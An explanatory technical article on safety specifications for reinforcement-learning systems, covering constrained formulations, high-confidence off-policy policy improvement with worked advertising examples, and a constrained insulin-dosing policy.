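# Safety specifications for reinforcement-learning systems: performance, fairness and privacy guarantees as constraints

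## What a safety specification says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions from the consequences of earlier ones. Robot controllers, insulin dosing programs and systems that pick advertisements can all learn this way. A safety specification is a written statement, usually mathematical, of what the system must not do, how people will measure whether it does, and how sure they must be that it won't before they use it.

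At each step the system observes a situation (or "state"), takes an action and receives a reward, a number its designers chose to express how well things are going. Its policy is the rule for picking an action in each situation. A policy may involve chance. For example, it may brake nine times out of ten in a given situation and swerve the tenth. Each run of a policy produces a history, the ordered record of situations, actions and rewards, and the total reward in a history is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one received now. The same policy can yield a different return on each run, so the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The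 standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and action, apart from chance.

A system can learn by trial, running its current policy and adjusting it after seeing what happens. In health care or driving, trials are expensive and may hurt someone. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives this as a main reason to learn from stored data instead. The learner then receives a fixed set of histories, typically from the policy already in use (the baseline policy), and must propose a better policy without trying anything out. This avoids harm during learning, but someone must then decide whether to trust a policy that has never run.

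### Why a penalty in the reward is not a guarantee

Designers usually have an amount of harm in mind, but they can't specify it directly with the obvious way to discourage harm, which is to subtract it from the reward. If cₜ measures the harm done at step t, the designer replaces the reward rₜ with rₜ − λcₜ, and the learner maximises the new total. The weight λ sets how much reward is deducted per unit of harm, and the method doesn't show which λ would produce the intended amount of harm.

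Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, used a deliberately simple problem to show what happens when the weight is guessed wrongly. They predicted job applicants' aptitude from a single résumé score, and wanted the average prediction errors for two groups of applicants to lie within 0.1 of each other. On their simulated data the right weight was about 4.9. At half that weight the gap between the groups was well above 0.1, and at double the weight the predictions were less accurate than they needed to be. The researchers could find the right weight only because they had invented the population and could draw as much data from it as they wanted, which a user with one data set cannot do.

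Some problems have no right weight. Suppose that a system chooses once between a risky action, with reward 1 and harm 1, and a safe action with neither, and that average harm may not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. The learner always takes the risky action if λ is below 1 and never takes it if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, including the forbidden ones. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves a similar result for the smooth problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x under a limit. Every weight gives an answer at one end of the range, and none gives the correct point in between. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a reinforcement-learning problem in which no linear combination of the rewards can produce the best policy.

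Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits help with accountability, which matters more outside the laboratory. A finished system either meets a stated limit or doesn't, so an outsider can check it. An engineer can also relax a requirement by lowering a penalty weight, but that change looks like routine tuning.

According to *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), every optimal policy of the penalised problem meets the limit if the state also records the cost accumulated so far and the penalty for breaking the limit is large enough. But a learner with finite data has no assurance of finding an optimal policy. Thomas and colleagues argued in 2017 that a penalised learner can settle on a solution that looks harmless on the data at hand but does considerable harm on new cases. Raising λ does not fix this, because the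 penalty is applied to the estimated harm, and the estimate is wrong. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues observed this problem in simulated insulin dosing, where a learner with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common.

Replacing the penalty with a hard limit removes the need to choose a weight, but a limit that holds on the training data may still fail on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues concede. A guarantee therefore needs both a limit and a separate claim about how misleading the training data can be.

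### The parts of a specification

In ordinary words, a safety specification might read, "The new dosing policy must, with 95% confidence, cause no more low blood sugar than the current one; otherwise, the current one stays." This example contains most of what a complete specification needs.

The quantity measured must be a number that someone can compute or estimate from histories, such as accidents per trip, minutes of low blood sugar per day, or the difference in approval rates between two groups, which fairness requirements usually use. The limit may be a fixed budget or, as here, whatever the baseline policy achieves. The two can be combined into one constraint function g, the quantity minus the limit, so that a policy is acceptable when g is at most 0. Differential privacy does not fit this form. It restricts how much the output of the learning algorithm may depend on any one person's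 data, so it is a property of the algorithm and cannot be established by inspecting a single policy.

Readers of a guarantee most easily miss its source of randomness. "With 95% probability" has no meaning until they know what varies, which is commonly one of three things.

- Single steps. A vehicle that acts correctly at 99.9% of steps sounds safe, but over a trip of 1,000 steps, with independent errors, only about 37% of trips would be free of error.
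- Single runs. The policy is fixed, and the probability is the share of trips, days or patients for which things go well.
- The training data. Had a hospital recorded other patients, the algorithm would have returned another policy, and the probability concerns how often it returns a bad one.

The 2017 paper by Thomas and colleagues distinguishes the chance that a given policy behaves badly from the chance that an algorithm returns a policy with a high chance of behaving badly. Only the second depends on the data. From here on, the failure probability δ is the largest allowed chance that the learning algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. One guarantee can involve both kinds of chance. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limit applies to the expected cost over runs. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every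 policy the learner tries stays within that limit. It still allows a single run to go far over the limit.

That example also applies during learning, unlike many specifications. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort algorithms by whether safety holds throughout training or only once training has converged, and several of the best-known methods have neither guarantee in their table. Safety during training is hard to guarantee. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that covers K successive policy updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability of one update. To cover 1,000 updates at 95%, δ can be at most 1 in 20,000. Even then, the policies stay within the limit only up to a margin, which shrinks with more runs per update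 and less biased estimates. If the starting policy is unsafe, the violation decays towards that margin over successive updates, so some harm occurs in the meantime. The team used this method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledges that its implementation did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

Finally, a specification should state what happens when the algorithm cannot meet it. An algorithm that learns from stored data can return "No Solution Found", meaning it could not show that any new policy was acceptable, and the baseline policy stays in use. A robot already learning by trial and error needs a different fallback. When no update satisfies the constraint, the algorithm of Mestres and colleagues ignores the task objective for that step and changes the policy only to reduce the violation.

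### The main mathematical forms

The most common form is a limit on an expected total. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process in which each step carries a cost cₜ beside the reward rₜ, and the problem is to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d,

where E denotes the average over runs and d is the budget. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to its convenience: the cost total has the same structure as the return, so the existing machinery of reinforcement learning carries over. Methods for enforcing it on simulated robots make up a field of their own.

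A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in its worst runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested policies from five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per run. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, though most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all runs. The clearest case is the algorithm CPO on one task, where the average cost was 19, within the budget, but the average for the worst tenth of runs was 139.

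To control individual runs one can limit the probability of a bad one:

Pr(Σₜ cₜ ≤ d) ≥ p.

With p = 0.95, at least 95% of runs must stay within the budget. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an equivalent statement, that the 95th percentile of total cost must not exceed d. A close relative, which control engineers know as a joint chance constraint, requires the system to stay inside a set S of safe states for the whole run:

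Pr(sₜ ∈ S for every t) ≥ p.

A strict enough limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per run can stand in for a limit on the probability of any unsafe step, because that probability is never larger than the expected number. For example, a policy with an expected 0.05 unsafe steps per run is wholly safe on at least 95% of runs. But the substitute rejects some policies that the original requirement would allow. A policy that is unsafe on 4% of runs, for 100 steps each time, is wholly safe on 96% of runs but has an expected 4 unsafe steps per run.

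Stricter again is a limit at every step,

Pr(cₜ ≤ ξₜ) = 1 for every t,

where the threshold ξₜ may change as the run proceeds, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues show that this form can also express a budget that no run may exceed: set the threshold at each step to whatever remains of the budget. There is a real disagreement over when such strictness is right. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive budget for expected cost misstates the aim wherever any violation is unacceptable. *ProSh* (2025) presents a small problem much like the coin toss above, in which the best policy under an average limit of 0.5 mixes two actions equally, and a rule against every individual violation would block one of them. Which is correct depends on the harm. Averages make sense for wear on a machine or money spent, where a bad day and a good day offset each other. Injuries do not offset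 each other in that way.

Some requirements concern order in time and fit badly into a running total. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, has operators for them: G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). As *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a rule against collisions takes the form

G ¬collision,

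with ¬ for "not", while F goal requires that the system reach its goal at some point. "Do not enter until you have permission" becomes ¬enter U permission. Where certainty is out of reach, the designer attaches a probability, and P≥p(φ) means that a run satisfies the formula φ with probability at least p. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this notation and gives the exact meaning of a safety formula: every run that violates it does so within some finite stretch, after which nothing can repair the violation. G ¬collision qualifies, since the first collision settles the matter. F goal does not, because however long the system has wandered, it may still arrive. The distinction has a practical use, since a shield, a component that checks each action against a rule and replaces those that would break it, needs violations that it can recognise in finite time.

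All of these forms describe a policy. The remaining one describes the algorithm that produced it:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the training data, a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g is the constraint function. D is the only source of randomness. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that satisfy such constraints Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The function g can contain an average over runs or the probability of a bad run, so this form adds a layer on top of the earlier ones. An algorithm that always answers No Solution Found satisfies the constraint, because that answer counts as acceptable. Judging such an algorithm therefore also requires knowing how often it returns a new policy and how much data it needs to do so.

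### Two policies with the same average

Policy A drives a car and causes one accident on every trip. Policy B causes ten accidents on one trip in ten and none on the other nine. Both average one accident per trip, but which of them counts as safe depends on the form of the specification.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents per trip at most 1 | 1: acceptable | 1: acceptable |
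| At most one accident on at least 95% of trips | 100% of trips: acceptable | 90% of trips: rejected |
| No accident on at least 85% of trips | 0% of trips: rejected | 90% of trips: acceptable |
| Average over the worst tenth of trips at most 1 | 1: acceptable | 10: rejected |
| G ¬accident | rejected | rejected |

Whether a limit on the probability of a bad trip favours A or B depends on what counts as a bad trip, which somebody has to decide before the limit can be written mathematically. "At most one accident on 95% of trips" allows A and rules out B. But a passenger who cares only about getting home without an accident would choose B, and the third row of the table gives that passenger's specification.

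The table assumes that the accident rates are known, but a learner has only recorded trips. The probability that ten trips under policy B include no accident is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, a penalty on observed accidents would not count against B, however large the penalty.

Suppose the guarantee is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where g is 0.95 minus a policy's true share of trips with at most one accident, and δ is 0.05. A simple algorithm picks one policy, runs it under supervision on 59 new trips not used to choose it, and returns it only if every trip had at most one accident. A policy whose true share is below 95% passes with probability less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, so the guarantee holds as long as the trips are independent and later trips resemble them. Policy B passes about twice in a thousand attempts, and policy A always passes. A policy with a true share of 96% is acceptable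 but passes only about 9% of the time; otherwise, the algorithm returns No Solution Found. Using more test trips and tolerating a few bad ones would raise that figure. Most work in this field aims to reduce the amount of data needed and to test a policy on histories produced by another policy, since running an untested policy for 59 trips is hazardous even under supervision.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

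None of these forms covers a harm that the person writing the specification did not think of. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. The accident specification, for example, counts a scraped bumper and a death as one accident each. It leaves out collisions between other cars that swerved out of the way, and a policy could satisfy it while frightening cyclists. More data and a smaller δ increase confidence about the number of accidents, but they do not add the missing harms to the specification.

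## A marketing policy that must not do worse than the one in use

A company that advertises on its own website has a policy for choosing which offer each visitor sees, and it records how visitors respond. If an analyst proposes a new policy that turns out to be worse, the company loses clicks and sales until someone notices, so it has good reason to ask for evidence before trying the policy on any visitor. In 2015 Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked on this problem with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe, whose software selects advertisements for many large websites.

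*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls a learning algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with expected return below a limit ρ₋ is at most δ. The user chooses ρ₋ and δ. The constraint function g is therefore ρ₋ minus the new policy's expected return. In the paper's experiments, ρ₋ was an estimate of the baseline policy's return, so if the estimate is too low, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still be worse than the baseline.

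Someone must also decide what counts as return. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees* compares two imaginary policies. Under the first, half of all visits end in a click and nobody comes back, which gives 0.5 clicks both per visit and per visitor. Under the second, four visitors make 17 visits and click six times, which gives 0.35 clicks per visit but 1.5 per visitor. If the first policy were in use, a rule that clicks per visit must not fall would reject the second, although it brings in three times as many clicks per visitor. The Adobe work therefore treats all of one person's visits as a single history, with a reward of 1 for each click.

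### Estimating a new policy from old records

The company has histories from the baseline policy b and wants the expected return J(π) of a new policy π. Importance sampling gives an estimate without running π. The probability of a history h under π is

Pr(h | π) = d(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where d is the distribution of first situations and P describes how visitors respond. The company knows neither. But it can write the expected return as a sum over histories and multiply and divide each term by the probability of that history under b:

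J(π) = Σₕ Pr(h | π) R(h) = Σₕ Pr(h | b) × [Pr(h | π) / Pr(h | b)] × R(h).

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(h). Since d and P are the same under both policies, they cancel, which leaves

w(h) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ).

The company knows both policies, so it can compute this product for every recorded history. The average of w(h)R(h) over histories from b is an unbiased estimate of J(π), meaning that its average over the data sets b could have produced equals J(π).

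In an example with a single visit, the baseline shows offer A with probability 0.8 and offer B with probability 0.2, and the new policy reverses these probabilities. Visitors click on A 5% of the time and on B 10% of the time. Each recorded showing of A gets weight 0.25 and each recorded showing of B gets weight 4, so the expected estimate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.10 = 0.09, which equals the new policy's click rate.

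The method fails for actions that the baseline never takes, because there are no records of what follows them. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is then too low on average, so a lower bound based on it still holds but may be too low to be useful. In practice, a company therefore needs data from a policy with some randomness. Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's study with Thomas used logs from two banks. At the first, a random strategy had produced only about 20,000 of some 200,000 interactions, and at the second, 250,000 of 4,000,000. The researchers validated and tested new policies only on these randomly generated interactions. They also made the new policies choose the preferred offer 90% of the time and another offer otherwise, since a policy closer to the random one is easier to evaluate. The resulting bound applies only to this partly random policy, so a company that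 deployed the version without randomness would have no bound for it.

Long histories make the estimate less reliable, because the weight is a product with one factor per step. Suppose the baseline picks each of two actions half the time and the new policy picks the first with probability 0.9. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 for the first action or 0.2 for the second. Over 20 steps the largest weight is 1.8²⁰, about 127,000, while a typical history, with ten actions of each kind, has weight 0.36¹⁰, or about 0.00004. The average weight is still 1, but its standard deviation is about 140. Most histories contribute almost nothing, and a few rare ones determine the estimate.

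In his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) used 500,000 histories from a random policy, each up to 100 steps long, to evaluate a better policy in a small grid of squares with four possible moves. The weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matches the true value to three decimal places. However, about 70% of them were close to zero, the largest was 68, and one could in principle have reached nearly 10⁶⁰.

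A variant, per-decision importance sampling, reduces the spread by weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. On the same histories, its estimates ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6. But Thomas found it poorly suited to lower bounds, because with negative rewards its smallest possible value was around −10⁵⁸. He shifted the rewards so that none were negative, which restored a minimum of zero but brought back most of the spread.

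### From an estimate to a lower bound

An unbiased estimate can still be far too high on the company's one data set. The company needs a number that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, does not exceed the true return. If this lower bound is at least ρ₋, the company can accept the new policy.

Suppose that the baseline's return is 0.50 and the weighted returns for the new policy average 0.56. All of them lie between 0 and 10, and δ is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values between 0 and b, gives

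J(π) ≥ average − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of histories. With 10,000 histories the amount subtracted is 10 × √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.12, and the lower bound is about 0.44. The company rejects the policy. With 100,000 histories and the same average, the lower bound is about 0.52 and the company accepts. The rejection means only that 10,000 histories are too few for this method.

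Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, so it must allow for the most spread-out data that the range permits. An empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance, and the range then matters much less as n grows. Student's t-test ignores the range, treats the average as normally distributed, which is approximately true for large n, and subtracts about 1.645 standard errors from it. If the weighted returns have standard deviation 1.5 and there are 10,000 histories, the amount subtracted is 1.645 × 1.5 / √10,000, or about 0.025. The lower bound is then about 0.535, and the company accepts the new policy.

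| Method | What it assumes about the weighted returns | Lower bound, 10,000 histories | Lower bound, 100,000 histories | Histories needed to reach 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | independent, known range | 0.44 | 0.52 | about 41,600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | independent, known range | 0.51 | 0.55 | about 7,200 |
| Student's t-test | independent, average normally distributed | 0.535 | 0.55 | about 1,700 |

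The average and standard deviation are held fixed in the table. Most of the gap between Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test arises because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance. The empirical Bernstein bound does, and it closes much of the gap without assuming normality.

The range of weighted returns can be much larger than 0 to 10. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested the bounds on 20-step histories from a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, although the largest in 100,000 histories was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The weighted return cannot be below zero, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave −129,703. Anderson's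 inequality gave a higher bound, 0.055, because it depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it applies only when all the histories come from one policy.

Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound for the truncated returns also holds for the original ones, and the bound depends on c instead of the enormous range of the original returns. A small c discards too much of the return, but a large one loosens the bound. In the mountain-car data the best value was near 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so they chose it with one twentieth of the histories and computed the bound from the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses the same condition and calls the result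 "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error". The policy's return may be well above 0.154.

The bootstrap is another way to set the bound. It draws many samples, with replacement, from the recorded weighted returns and uses the spread of their averages. Thomas and his co-authors used 2,000 draws and the BCa version, which corrects for bias and skew. The method assumes that the recorded values represent the true distribution well, including its rare large values, but it doesn't assume that the distribution is normal.

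To compare error rates, Thomas and colleagues drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a known skewed distribution, computed a 95% lower bound on its mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time with small samples, and this rate approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes, and was slightly above 5% in a longer run in the dissertation.

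The t-test tends to be conservative here because the data are skewed. A sample without any of the rare large values has a low average, and a sample with one has a large standard deviation, so the lower bound is low in both cases. Thomas and his co-authors note that this is not guaranteed. They call algorithms that use the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because these methods rest on a reasonable but false assumption.

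They argue for using the approximate bounds anyway. Even the truncated bound assumes that future visitors will respond as past ones did, and advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because this isn't true. A slightly wrong assumption about averages may matter less than this one. The argument is fair for advertising, where a mistake loses some clicks. But it doesn't make the approximate bounds more valid, and a user who relies on it accepts two sources of error instead of one.

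### Choosing a policy and then testing it

An algorithm that searches for a new policy, rather than testing a single given one, can have a higher risk of a false pass. If it tests two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one falsely passes can reach 10%, and a real search covers thousands of policies.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* deals with this by splitting the data. Candidate selection uses one fifth of the histories to choose a single policy. The safety test then uses the remaining four fifths to compute a lower bound on that policy's performance. If the bound is below ρ₋, the algorithm returns No Solution Found. A policy whose true performance is below ρ₋ passes this single test with probability at most δ, however badly candidate selection goes, provided that the bound is valid.

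A poor choice of candidate still wastes the data. The algorithm therefore uses the training histories to predict the lower bound each policy would get in the safety test. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. This estimate comes from weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories. Doing so introduces bias but greatly reduces variance. The bias does not affect the guarantee because the safety test doesn't use this estimate.

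When there are few histories, candidate selection tends to find policies that do very well on the training data but then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore mixed each candidate with the baseline. If the mixing parameter α is 0.5, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 in the mixed policy. They chose α by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data.

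### Grid, mountain car and marketing

The team tested the method on three simulated problems, always with δ = 0.05. On mountain car, they ran the algorithm once on data sets of different sizes and averaged the results over 100 trials. With the truncated bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when given 50 histories, but it found improvements with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation was used. With 5,000 histories, all three kinds of bound led to an optimal policy. The bootstrap needed the least data and the truncated bound the most.

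The algorithm then improved its policy repeatedly, gathering new histories with the best policy accepted so far. New histories arrived in batches of 100 on the grid, 50 on mountain car, and 50 to 500 in the marketing problem. The grid was four squares by four, with a reward of −1 per move, at most ten moves and a decent handwritten baseline policy. Gathering data with better policies helped. After 200 histories on mountain car, the repeated version had an average return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for the single-run algorithm with the t-test or bootstrap.

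With the bootstrap, the repeated version could accept improvements after as few as 50 histories. At that point the safety test uses only 40 weighted returns, which may well include none of the rare large values that the bootstrap needs in its sample. Even so, no run accepted a bad policy on the grid or in marketing, and on mountain car the error rate was below 0.6% for every bound. The marketing result is weak evidence because its curves are averages over only ten trials. If each trial had a 5% chance of an error, all ten would be error-free about 60% of the time.

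Both 2015 papers ran their marketing policies only in a simulator built from real data, although they describe the problem itself as using real data. In the evaluation paper, the data came from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The simulator described each user by 31 numbers, and the policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user. The baseline earned about 0.0765 clicks per history, and a policy from one of Adobe's learning algorithms earned about 0.086, an improvement of 12%.

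Clicks were rare and close to random, so proving the improvement took a lot of data. With 2 million histories, the truncated bound gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077, just above the baseline. Thomas and colleagues note that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. Another 3 million histories raised the bound to 0.0803. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a lower bound above −22. In his dissertation, Thomas combined the truncated bound with the shifted per-decision weights and needed far less data. With 100,000 histories, the lower bound was 0.00447 clicks per showing, against 0.00432 for the baseline.

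The marketing runs in the improvement paper used at most 3,000 histories, which was enough for the algorithm to accept a change even with the truncated bound. That simulator used data from a different company, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The tasks also differ, because the evaluation method had to assess whatever policy it was given, while the improvement algorithm could choose one predicted to pass.

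The logs from the two banks provide the closest evidence to a field test. On the second bank's data, the bootstrap gave the highest confidence for a given level of performance, followed by the t-test and the truncated bound, the same order as in simulation. On the first bank's data, a policy trained for clicks per visitor had the best lower bound on that measure, and one trained for immediate clicks had the best lower bound on clicks per visit. These results are lower bounds computed from records. Theocharous and colleagues do not report how the new policies performed with live visitors, so we cannot tell from the logs how often the bounds were wrong.

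The method needs a lot of data, but much less than earlier algorithms with guarantees, which aimed to come close to the best possible policy. Thomas's dissertation cites one that would need about 10¹⁷ time steps on a grid similar to his. On his own grid, his method found a high-confidence improvement after about 1,000. Much of the saving comes from requiring only that the new policy be no worse than a stated limit.

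### Repeated improvement and a published correction

The repeated algorithm, Daedalus, gathers new histories in each round, selects a candidate policy and tests it. Each round has failure probability δ, and these probabilities can add up, as they do over the successive updates of Mestres and colleagues.

The 2015 paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ, which is wrong for more than two rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ, or 1 if kδ is larger, and credited Dohyun P. Kim with finding the mistake. The corrected bound follows from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With δ = 0.05, the bound after ten rounds is 50% rather than 10%, and after twenty rounds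 it is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or about 40% for ten rounds. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether this smaller bound holds. A user who wants 95% confidence over ten rounds can set δ to 0.005 in each, but must fix the number of rounds in advance. In the worked example, this raises the number of histories needed under Hoeffding's inequality from about 41,600 to about 74,000 per round. The increase is moderate because the formula depends only on the logarithm of δ.

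The experiments also departed from the theory in a way the erratum does not address. Daedalus discards its test data after each accepted policy, but the version used in the experiments, Daedalus2, keeps them so that later safety tests have more histories. An early test result influences which policy gathers the next data, and those data influence the next candidate, so the old test histories are no longer independent of the policy under test. Strictly, the guarantee for Daedalus2 holds only until the first change of policy, and only with the truncated bound. Thomas and colleagues expected the effect of this dependence to be small compared with the conservatism of that bound, and the low error rates suggest that they were right for these three problems.

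### A proof checked by machine

A mistake such as 2δ can survive peer review, which is one reason to have a computer check the mathematics. In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) did this for the estimate and for a confidence interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. They used HOL4, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from definitions and earlier theorems.

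Their proof follows the derivation above. It changes from the probabilities of one policy to those of the other, cancels the unknown terms, sums out anything the learner cannot observe, and averages over histories. The proof applies to any integrable quantity computed from a history, so the method used to estimate the return could also estimate how often a patient's blood sugar falls too low.

Earlier proofs by hand covered either discrete or continuous probabilities, and the new one also covers mixtures of the two. Such mixtures arise easily, for example when a dosing program adds random noise to an insulin dose but caps the size of the noise. The two extreme doses then each have a positive probability, while the doses between them have a continuous distribution.

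The formal version also had to list every precondition. The baseline must give positive probability to every action the new policy could take. All histories must have the same length, though shorter ones can be padded with steps in which nothing happens. The histories must be independent, and the weighted returns must have known bounds. Yeager and colleagues left checking actual software to future work. They also used Hoeffding's confidence interval, which the mountain-car experiment showed to be useless for long histories, and their results do not include the truncated bound that made the method practical.

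### Confidence bounds since then

Later researchers have mostly tried to get tighter bounds from the same records. One approach weights individual situations, rather than whole histories, by how much more often the new policy reaches them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the best achievable error then grows polynomially with the length of the history, where it could otherwise grow exponentially. This approach assumes that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action. In marketing, the 31 numbers would therefore have to contain everything about a visitor's past that affects the next click. Whole-history weights don't need this assumption, so they remain valid when the policy sees only part of the situation.

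Other researchers have worked on the tail. The same survey describes a 2024 method that smooths the weights logarithmically instead of cutting them off. Its bounds are valid for selecting a policy as well as for evaluating one. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) drops the requirement that rewards have a known maximum. It assumes only that the weighted reward, raised to some power between 1 and 2, has a finite average, which allows distributions with infinite variance. Its results are for single decisions, such as one advertisement per visitor, so they avoid the long products of weights.

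A learned model of the environment can generate histories that are missing from the records. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combined such models with the bootstrap to get approximate bounds, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this work for problems with a finite list of situations and actions. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together. Theocharous and colleagues chose importance sampling because accurate simulators of advertising are hard to learn, and that objection applies to any method whose interval depends on the model being right.

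All these bounds concern an average over visitors. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, instead construct intervals for a single outcome under the new policy, also for one decision at a time. With high probability over the recorded data, the interval covers at least a stated share of future outcomes. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* bounds the whole distribution of losses, even when the analyst knows the past policy only approximately or the records omit something that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The 2015 method protects against neither problem. It needs the exact probability with which the old policy chose each advertisement, so a company that did not log those probabilities cannot compute the weights.

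## An insulin dosing policy that must not cause more low blood sugar

The marketing algorithm protects only the return. That is enough for a company worried only about losing clicks, but a medical treatment can score better overall and still cause more of one particular harm. People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they inject it, usually with an extra dose before each meal. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar high, which damages health over the years, while too large a dose causes hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that severe episodes can triple the five-year death rate.

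A bolus calculator is a program that recommends the dose before a meal. The one in their experiment uses the formula

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

CF is the fall in blood sugar expected from one unit of insulin, and CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit should cover. Suppose blood sugar is 158 mg/dL, the target is 108, the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF is 12.5 and CR is 10. The dose is 10 units, with 4 to correct blood sugar and 6 to cover the meal. With CR at 8.5 it would be about 11. The right values differ from patient to patient, and a doctor's first choice is an educated guess. A learning algorithm could improve on that guess using the patient's own records, treating each day as one history.

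### A separate measure of harm

The reward in the experiment came from earlier work on the same problem. The penalty for each minute is the squared distance of blood sugar from 108 mg/dL, divided by 3,246 if blood sugar is above 108 and by 1,623 if it is below. The return for the day is minus the average penalty. Blood sugar below the target therefore adds twice the penalty of blood sugar equally far above it.

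This still lets the learner accept more low blood sugar in exchange for less high blood sugar. The penalty is about 6.2 for a minute at 250 mg/dL and about 1.4 for a minute at 60. A policy that removes one minute at 250 can therefore add four minutes at 60 and still have a higher return, and a doctor may not want to accept this.

Thomas and colleagues therefore ask the user for a second score, r′(H), which is lower when the history H contains more of the harm in question. The constraint function is

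g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ],

where θ₀ is the baseline policy and θ is the new one. Since −r′ measures harm, g is the expected harm under the new policy minus the expected harm under the old one. In the simplest version, r′ is −1 for a day with a dangerous episode and 0 for any other day. If such days make up 10% of the total under the old policy and 7% under the new one, then g = −0.10 + 0.07 = −0.03, and the new policy is acceptable. In the main experiment, r′ was the part of the return that comes from minutes below 108.

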